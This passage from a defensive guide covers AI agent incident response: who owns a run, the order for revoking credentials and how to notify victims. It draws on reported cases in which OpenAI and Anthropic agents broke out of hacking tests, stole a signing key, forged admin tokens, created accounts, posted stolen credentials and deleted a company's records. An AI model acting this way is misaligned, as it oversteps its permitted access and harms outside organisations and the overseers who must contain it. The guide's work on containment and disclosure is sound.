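In the earlier example of false alarms, a pause cost $4,000 and averted about $9,000 of harm on average, so pausing on every alert was worthwhile. Suppose the owner will lose a bonus if the launch is late, so she treats each pause as if it cost $20,000. She would let every run that raised an alert continue. She could do this without being dishonest, since it's easy to believe an alert is false when you want it to be.

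Large developers face the same pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for expected stock market listings, their different approaches to safety risks threatened to put their models on different release timelines. An owner at either company would know how much depended on the next release.

One remedy is to take the agents away from the launch team and give them to an independent risk officer. But the risk officer would know less about the work and would have little control over it apart from stopping it. With no launch of her own to protect, she might also stop too much. It's probably better to leave the owner in the business and limit what she can do alone:

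- The responder can stop a run without asking the owner, and the owner can't cancel that stop by herself.
- Somebody whose pay and targets don't depend on the launch approves the restart.
- The company moves the launch date after a stop made in good faith, and doesn't count the delay against anyone.
- Anyone who overrules a recommendation to stop writes down the reason and signs it.

The third remedy is hard to stick to when a customer or an investor is waiting. The fourth takes little effort, and people tend to think more carefully about a decision when they have to sign it. OpenAI also has two bodies that could consider a disputed restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight. A small company could ask an outside adviser to review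 disputed restarts.

### Whether the owner becomes a scapegoat

A named owner may be blamed for a system she couldn't control. The best-known version of this objection is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced. They received much of the blame afterwards.

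An agent's owner can have even less control than those pilots. She may be asleep when the run goes wrong, and the log may contain thousands of actions. People at another company may have made the decisions that mattered most, such as how to train the model.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns against making scapegoats of OpenAI's agents by calling them "rogue" or "misaligned". It argues that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. Naming an owner helps prevent this only if the owner made some of those decisions. If the company names a junior engineer, it can blame both the engineer and the model.

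The reason to name one person is that when several people share responsibility, often nobody acts. With OpenAI's message board, and with the network that Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked, capable people shared responsibility for a run and nobody stopped it. Neither case proves that a named owner would have done better.

A common reply to the objection is that the named person must also be given authority, information and a blameless review, which looks for the causes of an incident without punishing people for honest mistakes. This reply is largely right, though all three are harder to provide than they sound.

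An owner's authority has to include the power to refuse a launch. An owner who can only stop agents after somebody else has chosen their tools and access is in a similar position to Elish's pilots. The operator should also check whether owners use their authority. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. An operator could likewise count how often its owners delay a launch or stop a run. A low count is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove anything on its own, because the agents may be behaving well.

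Keeping the owner informed is the hardest part, because no one can read everything that hundreds of agents do. People also tend to trust a system that has worked well so far, which IMDA calls automation bias. The owner can reasonably answer for whether a monitor was running, whether it had the permitted scope and whether its alerts reached a person, but not for missing one line in a log that nobody showed her.

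Anthropic's July disclosure is a useful example of blameless review. The company cites a "blameless postmortem culture" and approaches the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although its partner had built the environment. It can therefore accept responsibility without blaming an individual, but it can promise only how it will treat its own staff. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face incident, and no company's internal policy binds these investigators.

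A blameless review can also leave out too much. Mowshowitz wants to know what OpenAI's employees were thinking, and a company can publish that without naming them. For example, it could show other operators what to fix by writing that "the responder believed the scanning was part of the authorised test and didn't have the written scope".

It is fairest to judge the owner by her own decisions. An owner at PocketOS could have answered for whether the agent could reach a token that allowed it to delete the database, and for whether the backups were on the same volume, though no owner could have reacted in time to stop the deletion. If the operator can't give anyone control over decisions like these, it shouldn't let the agent run unattended.

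### The EU and Singapore

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also connects responsibility with authority. It requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, so the insurer is one. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide* also lists monitoring the system and keeping logs among the Article 26 duties.

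Operators don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, delayed them. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected.

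Even then, many agents will fall outside the duty. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that sets prices for health insurance would be covered, but one that only drafts claims letters probably wouldn't. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, although Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. So Article 26 probably wouldn't apply to a closed hacking test of an unreleased model. It probably still wouldn't apply if the model accidentally escaped the test environment, since the Act's rules on real-world testing cover planned trials.

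Singapore's framework covers more agents but is only guidance. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. It applies to any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, and states that the organisation and the humans who oversee the agents remain accountable for the agents' actions.

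It is also more practical than Article 26. It suggests responsibilities for leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Leaders set the escalation process, for example, and cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It recommends measuring how quickly people review an agent's requests, since very short times may mean the reviewers aren't reading the requests. If a supervisor can't be reached, the system should deny the action by default. But the suggested responsibilities don't specify who may stop an agent.

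An operator can use one ownership entry for both texts. For Article 26, it should add a record of the training and support the owner receives, and for Singapore, the results of its checks on human oversight. Neither Article 26 nor Singapore's suggested responsibilities call for a deputy, set hours or a response time. An insurer that followed only those texts could have a well-trained, properly authorised owner and still have nobody to answer a page overnight.

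## Revoking and replacing credentials

Under the insurer's plan, the head of claims can disable the claims agent's credentials without asking anyone. That cuts off the agent but may leave other ways in. If the agent copied an administrator's password to a public website, the password still works after the run ends, and a later agent or a stranger could use it. Responders have to work out which credentials the agent held or could have read, and replace them in an order that doesn't let anyone back in.

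### What an agent can hold

| Credential | What it does | What can survive its revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Lets a person or program log in | Sessions that are already open |
| API key | Identifies a program each time it sends a request to a service | Other keys that somebody created with it |
| Access token | Opens particular data for a short time, often an hour or less | The refresh token, which can obtain another |
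| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens without a new login, often for months | Earlier access tokens, until they expire |
| Service account | Gives software an account of its own, sometimes with several keys | Any key that responders overlook |
| Signing key | Signs the tokens that a login service issues | Accounts and keys that somebody created with forged tokens |

The signing key is the most dangerous credential to lose. When a user logs in, the login service creates a token containing the user's identity, permissions and an expiry time, and signs it with the key. Other services verify the signature, but many don't check with the login service that it issued the token. Anyone with a copy of the key can therefore forge a token for any user, including an administrator.

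Revoking a forged token achieves very little, because whoever holds the signing key can make another in seconds. The login service has no record of the forgeries, so responders can't list them. They have to replace the key and make every service reject tokens signed with the old one.

### Credentials before launch

Before a run starts, the operator should list every credential that the agent can use, and any key that can make those credentials. Part of the insurer's list might look like this:

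| Credential | What it opens | Lifetime | Who revokes it | Time in the last test | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive token | The claims in this run, to read only | 1 hour | On-call responder | 2 minutes | This run |
| Drafts account | The folder for draft letters | 30 days | On-call responder | 4 minutes | All letter drafting |
| Price database key | Repair prices | 90 days | The database's supplier, by phone | 50 minutes | All price checks |
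| Archive signing key | Everything in the archive, through forged tokens | 1 year | Head of IT | 25 minutes | Every login to the archive |

The agent should never hold the signing key, but the insurer lists the key because the archive token depends on it. If the insurer can't revoke the price database key without a 50-minute phone call, it should find a faster way to cut off access before launch, such as blocking the key at its own gateway.

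Each run should have its own credentials. If 40 runs share one key, the logs can't show which run misused it, and revoking it stops all 40. Narrow permissions help too, because an agent that can only read claims can't delete them.

Short lifetimes limit how long a copied credential is useful. If an agent copies a one-hour token 20 minutes after the insurer issues it, the copy works for only 40 minutes. But GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reports that 60.4 per cent of the identities it studied held long-lived secrets. Even a short lifetime can't prevent fast harm, since an agent can delete a database well within an hour.

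It's safer still if the agent never sees the credential. Anthropic requires API keys to be kept outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to a gateway, which adds the key and passes the request on. The agent can't copy the key, though it can still misuse the access that the gateway gives it. Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or customer data.

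A list of issued credentials will miss those that people have left in files. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a token from an unrelated file. The operator should search the files that an agent can read and remove any credentials it finds. The operator can also plant decoys, which look like working credentials but give no access and raise an alert when anyone tries them. The team that defended against an autonomous agent's attack in July 2026 said it should have had decoys in place, according to SANS, a security training institute. An agent that tries every credential it finds will probably trigger a decoy that a careful human intruder might avoid.

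The operator should test revocation on a live run by having a responder revoke the credential and measure how long the agent can keep using it. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even if the login service has since revoked it. SANS suggests a wider test of asking how long it would take to replace every credential in the organisation, and when staff last actually did it.

### The order of replacement

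The on-call responder should revoke the agent's own credentials while ending the run. If the agent may have taken others, the work should go in this order:

1. Block new issuance. Stop the affected accounts from obtaining tokens, creating keys or adding users. Otherwise somebody can replace each credential as fast as responders revoke it.
2. Replace signing keys and administrator access. Create the new key on a machine that the agent couldn't reach, and make every service reject the old one. Disable any administrator account that nobody recognises.
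3. End all sessions, because a person or program that has already logged in may not need the credential again.
4. Replace dependent credentials, meaning everything that someone could have read with the access the agent had. Start with those that open stores of other credentials or control the monitoring.
5. Delete the accounts that the agent created, after copying their records for the investigation.
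6. Search caches, logs, code, backups and any outside sites the agent used for copies of credentials.
7. Verify that the operator's old credentials fail, by trying each one against the real service. Check that the new ones work as well.

If responders do step 4 before step 2, anyone who still has administrator access can read the new credentials. The search for copies often turns up a credential that responders didn't know the agent had. They then have to return to step 4, or to step 2 if it's a signing key.

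A small incident doesn't need all of this. If an agent pastes one key to the price database into a draft letter, the insurer can replace the key, remove the old one from the letter and check that it no longer works.

### Four hours with the old signing key

Suppose the insurer discovers at 09:30 that its claims agent has copied the archive's signing key to a public website. IT staff replace all the ordinary tokens at 10:00. Replacing the signing key would log out 800 employees in the middle of the morning, so the head of IT puts it off until 14:00, and a stranger finds the key before then.

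| Time | What happens | What works afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | IT revokes the ordinary tokens and issues new ones | The old tokens fail, but the stranger can forge new ones |
| 11:15 | The stranger forges an administrator token and creates an account called "archive-backup" | The account has its own password and no longer needs the key |
| 12:30 | The stranger reads the new price database key, which IT issued at 10:00 | The stranger can use the replacement |
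| 14:00 | IT replaces the signing key | Forged tokens fail, but the new account's password and the price database key still work |

Between 10:00 and 14:00, all of this remains open to anyone with the signing key:

- They can act as any user of the archive, including an administrator.
- They can read or change any claim.
- They can create accounts and keys that will outlast the signing key.
- They can copy the credentials that IT has just replaced.
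- They can do it all with tokens that look valid in the archive's logs.

At 14:00 the insurer has to start again. It should end every session, disable accounts created since the agent first had the key, and replace every credential it issued at 10:00. If it had replaced the signing key at 10:00 and each employee had lost ten minutes to logging in again, staff would have lost about 133 hours in total. They lose that time anyway at 14:00, and the insurer also has to do a second rotation and may have a data breach to deal with.

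Some login services also accept both the old and new keys for a while, so that nobody has to log in again. This is useful in routine maintenance, but in this example a 24-hour overlap would let the stranger keep forging tokens until 14:00 on Wednesday. Responders should turn off the overlap during an incident.

An operator can detect forged tokens by logging every token the login service issues. If a token in use isn't in the log, somebody else probably has the key.

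### OpenAI's credentials in July

Agents took control of OpenAI's package service on 26 June. They started with the credential that many research workloads shared, then created two administrator accounts for themselves. On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the access it had found, but agents could still get new credentials. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, they obtained access tokens valid for a year from the rebuilt service.

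On 13 July, agents stole the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens. Within about half an hour, they used a forged token to list the service's users and permissions. The 5 July revocation couldn't have covered this key, because the agents stole it eight days later.

The key still worked on 19 July, when other agents used it to regain administrator access. Earlier activity had left it in a part of the service's cache that anyone with access to the service could read without logging in. The key was encrypted, but the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens were there too. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep hidden software running in the service, because they could make new administrator credentials at any time.

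This gave the agents a route to many more secrets. Later that day they read 956, including the package service's master keys and the security monitoring tool's credentials. Responders should treat everything in such a store as stolen, even if the logs show no later use. They should replace the monitoring tool's credentials early, since they rely on that tool to see whether the rest of the rotation is working.

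According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed the agents' 22 administrator accounts. An agent had created one administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it about eight hours later, at 00:55. A search for such accounts should cover the whole period in which agents could have had administrator access. In this case, that period began weeks before the 19 July alert.

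Replacing the signing key more often might have helped, but only if a replacement had fallen in the six days between the theft and the reuse. Regular searches for keys in places where agents can write would probably have been more useful. OpenAI might then have found the key before the agents did and learned that somebody had stolen it.

### Other people's credentials

An agent may also find credentials that belong to someone outside the organisation, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly. On 26 May, in a workload unrelated to the July intrusion, they found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository. For the July intrusion, GitGuardian cites an OpenAI update of 28 July that lists exposed credentials for four accounts at four public services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from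 the other two.

The operator can't rotate these credentials, because only the owner or the issuing service can. The operator also must not test them, because testing a password means logging in to somebody else's account without permission, which may be illegal and adds another suspicious login for the owner to investigate.

The agent's own records may show whether the credential worked. Before one of OpenAI's agents posted its 14 Hugging Face credentials for others to use, it confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. If the records don't show this, responders should assume the credential works, however old it is. GitGuardian found that 64 per cent of the valid secrets it had first detected in 2022 were still active in January 2026.

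The operator can still stop its own agents from using the credential by deleting the copies they can reach and blocking requests that contain it. It should keep one copy in restricted storage until the owner has dealt with the problem. Responders should then tell the owner where the agent found the credential, when the agent used it and what for. If they can't tell whose it is, the service that issued it can usually identify the owner. Messages should identify the credential only by its last few characters, because emailing all of it creates another copy.

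A credential's owner may already know that it has been compromised. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a broader precautionary rotation and recommends that users replace their access tokens. The contact was still useful because the matching credentials helped link the two investigations.

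Some stolen credentials give access to other companies' services. The secrets that agents took from Hugging Face's production systems included dozens of such API keys. OpenAI couldn't have replaced these keys, and Hugging Face would have needed to replace them separately with each service.

### Three conventional failures

Human intruders have exploited incomplete rotations in much the same way. In October 2023, somebody broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare meant to replace them all. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that it missed one access token and three service accounts out of thousands because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

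An intruder began trying the Cloudflare credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. Two days later, the intruder created an account resembling an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. After an alert on 23 November, Cloudflare disabled the service account within 35 minutes and found the intruder's own account 48 minutes later. But the last known activity came the next morning, shortly before Cloudflare removed remote-control software the intruder had installed.

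Cloudflare then replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them. It also replaced the strongly encrypted secrets in the copied code, which looks wise given what OpenAI's agents did with an encrypted key. Prince and colleagues add that the intruder had read internal tickets about rotating secrets and responding to the Okta breach. An operator should keep its rotation plan where its agents, and anyone using their credentials, can't read it.

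The simplest rule from this is that operators should revoke unused credentials. Revoking a credential that nobody uses breaks nothing, and if something does break, the operator learns that its list was wrong.

Salesloft's first response in 2025 was too narrow in a different way. The company makes Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, which connects to customers' other software through OAuth tokens. These tokens let one service use another without knowing the customer's password. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. The intruders used the tokens mostly between 8 and 18 August to take data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected,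 according to The Hacker News (2025).

Salesloft issued an alert on 20 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. Eight days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warned that the theft extended to other connections and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

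The customers weren't necessarily at fault. Their tokens were in another company's systems and may not have been on their own lists of credentials. The same can happen to a business that connects a purchased agent to its email, files and customer records. Its inventory should therefore include the connections that the supplier holds, and staff should know how to cut them from their own side without waiting for the supplier.

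The breach of Trivy, a free security scanner maintained by Aqua Security, is the closest of these cases to OpenAI's. In late February 2026, intruders took a privileged token from the project's automated build system. The maintainers replaced credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concedes that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive". On 19 March, an intruder used credentials that still worked to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' secrets. The maintainers contained the attack in about three hours. On 22 March, the intruder returned, published more malicious files and exposed internal code.

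The failure on 1 March may have happened because the maintainers overlooked a credential, as Cloudflare did. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, raises another possibility. The maintainers didn't revoke all the old credentials at once, and the rotation took a few days, so the intruder could have used a token that still worked to steal the replacements.

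The two explanations call for different remedies. A better inventory would have caught an overlooked credential, but it wouldn't have protected replacements that the intruder could read. To protect those, the maintainers would have needed to cut off the old access before issuing new credentials. An operator usually can't tell in the first hours which problem it has, so it should do both.

### When replacement causes an outage

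In routine maintenance, staff normally issue a new credential, move every program to it, and then revoke the old one. This can avoid an interruption, but both credentials work during the changeover, and in an incident an intruder could keep using the old one. Responders to a serious incident should usually revoke the old credential first, even though some programs will stop working.

Even the routine method can go wrong. On 21 March 2025, Cloudflare was replacing the credentials its R2 storage service used to reach the underlying storage. Cloudflare's timeline shows that staff left a setting out of a command, so the new credentials went to the wrong environment. Staff believed production had the new credentials and removed the old ones at 20:37. The failures began at 21:38. All writes and about 35 per cent of reads failed for 1 hour and 7 minutes, according to Cyber Security News' *Password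 Rotation Error*.

Because the failures started an hour after the removal, a quick check at 20:40 might well have found nothing wrong. It's safer to confirm from the storage system's logs that production is using the new credentials before removing the old ones.

Wider lockouts interrupt other people's work too. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that after the Trivy attack, the foundation's infrastructure and security teams agreed to disable previously allowed actions, the automated steps that projects use to build and test software. A build that depends on a disabled action fails until somebody changes it. The disruption was probably justified, since an affected build could have sent its secrets to the intruder.

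Some operators will want to replace every credential they have after any serious incident. Whether that's sensible depends on how many the agent could have reached. Suppose the insurer has 60 credentials. Its logs show that the agent used 4 of them and could have read another 18, and there is no known route to the remaining 38. Replacing one in a hurry takes $100 of staff time and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $15,000 outage, so it costs $400 on average. If somebody misuses a credential, the harm is $200,000. (These figures are illustrative.)

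A rushed replacement is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 0.2 per cent. The chance is well above that for the 4 credentials the agent used. If each of the 18 it could have read has a 2 per cent chance of misuse, replacing one averts $4,000 of harm on average, ten times the cost. For the other 38, the chance might be 0.05 per cent, so replacing one averts only $100. Replacing the 22 credentials the agent used or could have read carries about a 36 per cent chance of at least one outage, compared with about 70 per cent for replacing all 60.

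So the insurer should replace the 22 immediately and use the routine method to replace the other 38 over the following weeks. But this depends on the insurer being right about what the agent could reach. Even a modest doubt about the inventory would raise the chance for the other 38 above 1 in 500. Cloudflare was wrong about which credentials were in use, and Salesloft's first revocation missed connections that the intruders had also compromised. If an operator can't show which credentials the agent couldn't reach, it should replace them all and warn its staff to expect outages.

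A large organisation can't rotate all its credentials instantly. Cloudflare's wider security effort, which included rotating the 5,000 credentials, ran from 27 November to 5 January. On 24 March, more than three weeks after Trivy's first rotation, Aqua Security still listed replacing credentials "across all environments" among its continuing work. During a rotation that long, what an intruder can still do depends on which credentials are replaced first, so the organisation has to rotate signing keys and administrator credentials on the first day.

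## Finding and telling the people affected

An operator can replace its own credentials, but a system that belongs to somebody else has to be repaired by its owner, who may not know that anything is wrong. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at the parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed Services Australia.

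The work should go in this order:

1. Establish whom the agent touched.
2. Find a contact who will act on the message.
3. Send a first notice, even if some facts are missing.
4. Update it at fixed times.
5. Help with the repair.
6. Publish.

Once the operator has identified one victim, it should tell that victim while it looks for others, because a full search can take months.

### Who needs to know

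Suppose the insurer's claims agent finds a garage's password on the internet and logs in to the garage's booking system. A flaw in the booking software lets it read more than the password should allow. It then posts some of the bookings and one of the insurer's own claims on a file-sharing site. The insurer now has to tell five groups.

| Group | In this example | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's customers | The person whose claim the agent uploaded | What the agent exposed, and what the insurer is doing about it |
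| Outside victims | The garage | What the agent did in its system |
| Platforms | The file-sharing site | Which account and files to remove, and which logs to keep |
| Software vendors | The maker of the booking software | How to reproduce the flaw |
| The public | Anyone who runs similar agents | What happened and how to prevent it, without instructions for using the flaw |

The garage should tell its customers about the bookings, since it knows these customers and the insurer doesn't. But it can do this only if the insurer gives it a list of the bookings the agent opened.

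A platform can often reach people whom the operator can't identify. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, about its agents' activity before publishing anything. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agents had interacted with. AISI contacted the other affected parties itself.

Telling the platform isn't always enough. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent also ran code through an application on Modal, a cloud computing service. According to Mondaq, the application belonged to a Modal customer who had left it open to anyone on the internet. Modal's own systems weren't breached, so the customer was the victim. An operator in this position should ask the platform to identify the customer and confirm that the customer received the message.

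Some agents cause trouble without breaking into anything. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes how researchers and journalists revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company had treated the wiki incident as a research finding and the Hugging Face incident as a security incident. The wiki's maintainers had pages to clean up under either label, though the distinction may help OpenAI's investigators.

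OpenAI has since adopted a broader test. It notifies organisations when its models may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise harmed a website through unintended behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. It now uses the term "agent spam" for posts that somebody else has to remove. The notification test is a good one for other operators to copy because it mostly depends on the effect on the recipient.

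### Searching old runs

The run that raised the alert is the easiest to investigate. Responders can list every address, account and credential in its log, and everything the agent uploaded. Earlier runs may have done the same thing without raising an alert.

In July, Anthropic looked for harm in 141,006 runs of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents for the search, but they overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. The July search seems to have missed it because of an error in choosing which runs to read.

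The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of helper agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed those.

The search found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it is accurate. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41 per cent of the time. An operator can test its search better by planting 50 invented transcripts in which an agent breaks into something. A search with that miss rate would find all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts. The operator should also check the network logs, which show connections from runs that nobody thought to read.

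In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI announced that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, according to Information Age. It has informed more than 100 organisations and expects the review to take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Most operators have far less data to review. If the insurer uses one run for each of its 1,200 daily claims, it has about 438,000 runs a year, and it can start with those that had the same task and access.

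Responders also have to work out whose system an address or credential belongs to. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing evidence. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that OpenAI's responders had been examining.

OpenAI might have linked the intrusion to its own tests earlier. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI had been running agents in hacking tests. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day, it could also have asked for the addresses involved and checked them against its own network logs. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI.

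### A contact who reads the message

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 02:42 on 10 September, Australian time. It used an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox in a daily sweep and didn't see the message until 14:12 the next day, almost 36 hours later. Information Age's timeline, drawn from the tabled documents, shows what followed:

- On Monday 14 September, after the weekend, cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real.
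- On 15 September they confirmed it and rated the impact as low. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national digital intelligence agency, at 17:26 and took the portal offline at 18:00.
- On 19 September the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

The portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay before the email and to the way OpenAI had sent it, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him accepting that this was a mistake.

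Writing to the security team was reasonable, since that team had to do the repair, but OpenAI also needed someone to confirm that they had read the message. The wording probably added to the delay. The email was about a "security vulnerability", and staff began by checking that the vulnerability existed. The email also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files, but staff would have been less likely to leave it until Monday if the subject line had been something like "Our agent entered your portal in June".

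Services Australia had its own failures. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the access. Neither that investigation nor the parliamentary inquiry appears to have published findings yet, so the tabled documents and the October hearing are the best public evidence.

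An operator should write to the victim's published security address and also telephone. If nobody confirms receipt within four hours, the operator should try the switchboard, then a senior manager, then the national cybersecurity agency. If the victim is a small business with no security staff, its web host may be able to pass on a message. By 30 July, three days after it first wrote to its three victims, Anthropic had reached only two of them. It later reported that it had notified everyone affected.

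The operator should also avoid sending warnings through any channel the agent could read. OpenAI's agents had harvested credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so a warning posted there might have reached other agents or anyone else who had found those credentials.

### How long four notices took

| Case | First action | Operator aware | Notice | Publication | Awareness to notice |
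|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication, date not given | After AISI had told GitHub | Not known |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | At least 29 days |

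In the first two cases, nearly all the delay came before the operator knew what its agents had done. Better monitoring might have let Anthropic notify its victims months earlier, whereas sending the notices faster once it knew would have gained only a weekend.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and at least another 29 to tell anyone outside the company. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since given notice more quickly in at least one case. KBC reports that when OpenAI's monitoring caught another intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, the company told the state within 48 hours.

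### Drafting the first notice

The insurer's first notice to the garage could read like this:

- Subject: Our AI agent entered your booking system on 4 March. Please call us today.
- What happened: An AI agent that we operate logged in with your garage's password, without your permission.
- Times: It first logged in at 02:14 UTC and last connected at 03:05 UTC.
- Accounts and addresses: It used your account "frontdesk2" and connected from 203.0.113.40.
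- Data and credentials: It opened 46 bookings, which contain names, phone numbers and number plates, and copied 12 of them to a file-sharing site. It also read a password for your email service that ends in "7q".
- What we have stopped: We ended the run at 03:05 and blocked our agents from connecting to your system. The file-sharing site removed the copies at 09:20.
- What we don't know: We don't know whether anybody downloaded the copies, or whether our earlier runs entered your system. We have checked 40 of 310 runs so far.
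- What you can do now: Change both passwords, and keep all your logs from 1 February onwards.
- Next update: We will write again by 17:00 tomorrow, even if we have nothing new.
- Publication: We will tell you before we publish anything, and we won't name you unless you agree.
- Contact: Joanna Pike, security manager, on her direct line at any hour. To check that this message is genuine, call the main number on our website and ask for her.

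The garage can search its own logs for the account and address, so it doesn't have to take the insurer's word for what happened. The last line matters because an unexpected email telling people to change their passwords looks like a scam.

The notice also gives the number of runs checked, which is more useful than saying that the insurer has found no evidence of further access. A "no evidence" statement can become broader as people repeat it. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had read parts of program files and settings, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the Australian minister reported no evidence that anyone had accessed "data". The briefing's author may have meant patient data, but the agent had viewed non-public statistics and the names of internal files.

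### Telling people early or waiting

An operator has good reasons to wait before notifying anyone. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, and a notice to the wrong organisation wastes that organisation's time. If the operator sends a hundred vague warnings, people may ignore the one that matters.

Anthropic's July disclosure is the best example of how disclosing quickly can make a report less accurate. Anthropic has since withdrawn its claim that the models believed their targets were simulated, and says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The same haste affected the search that missed the fourth incident. If Anthropic had waited for the full assessment, it would have published a more accurate explanation and the right number of incidents.

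A victim needs to know which account the agent used, so that it can change the password, and what the agent took. The operator can usually get both facts from the log within hours. Anthropic could have given its three victims those facts without any theory of what the models believed or why they did it.

The known facts about damage can also change. Anthropic's later assessment reports that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from the real company it attacked. Anthropic's July post mentioned stolen credentials and database access, but not the deletions. Anthropic may have told the company about them privately. If it didn't, the company needed a correction quickly, because deleted records are much easier to restore while recent backups still exist.

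Organisations also delete old logs. Services Australia's staff were still reviewing theirs on 18 September, 91 days after the agent entered the portal. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had none left from that morning. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, such an organisation would have had more than a month to find and copy them.

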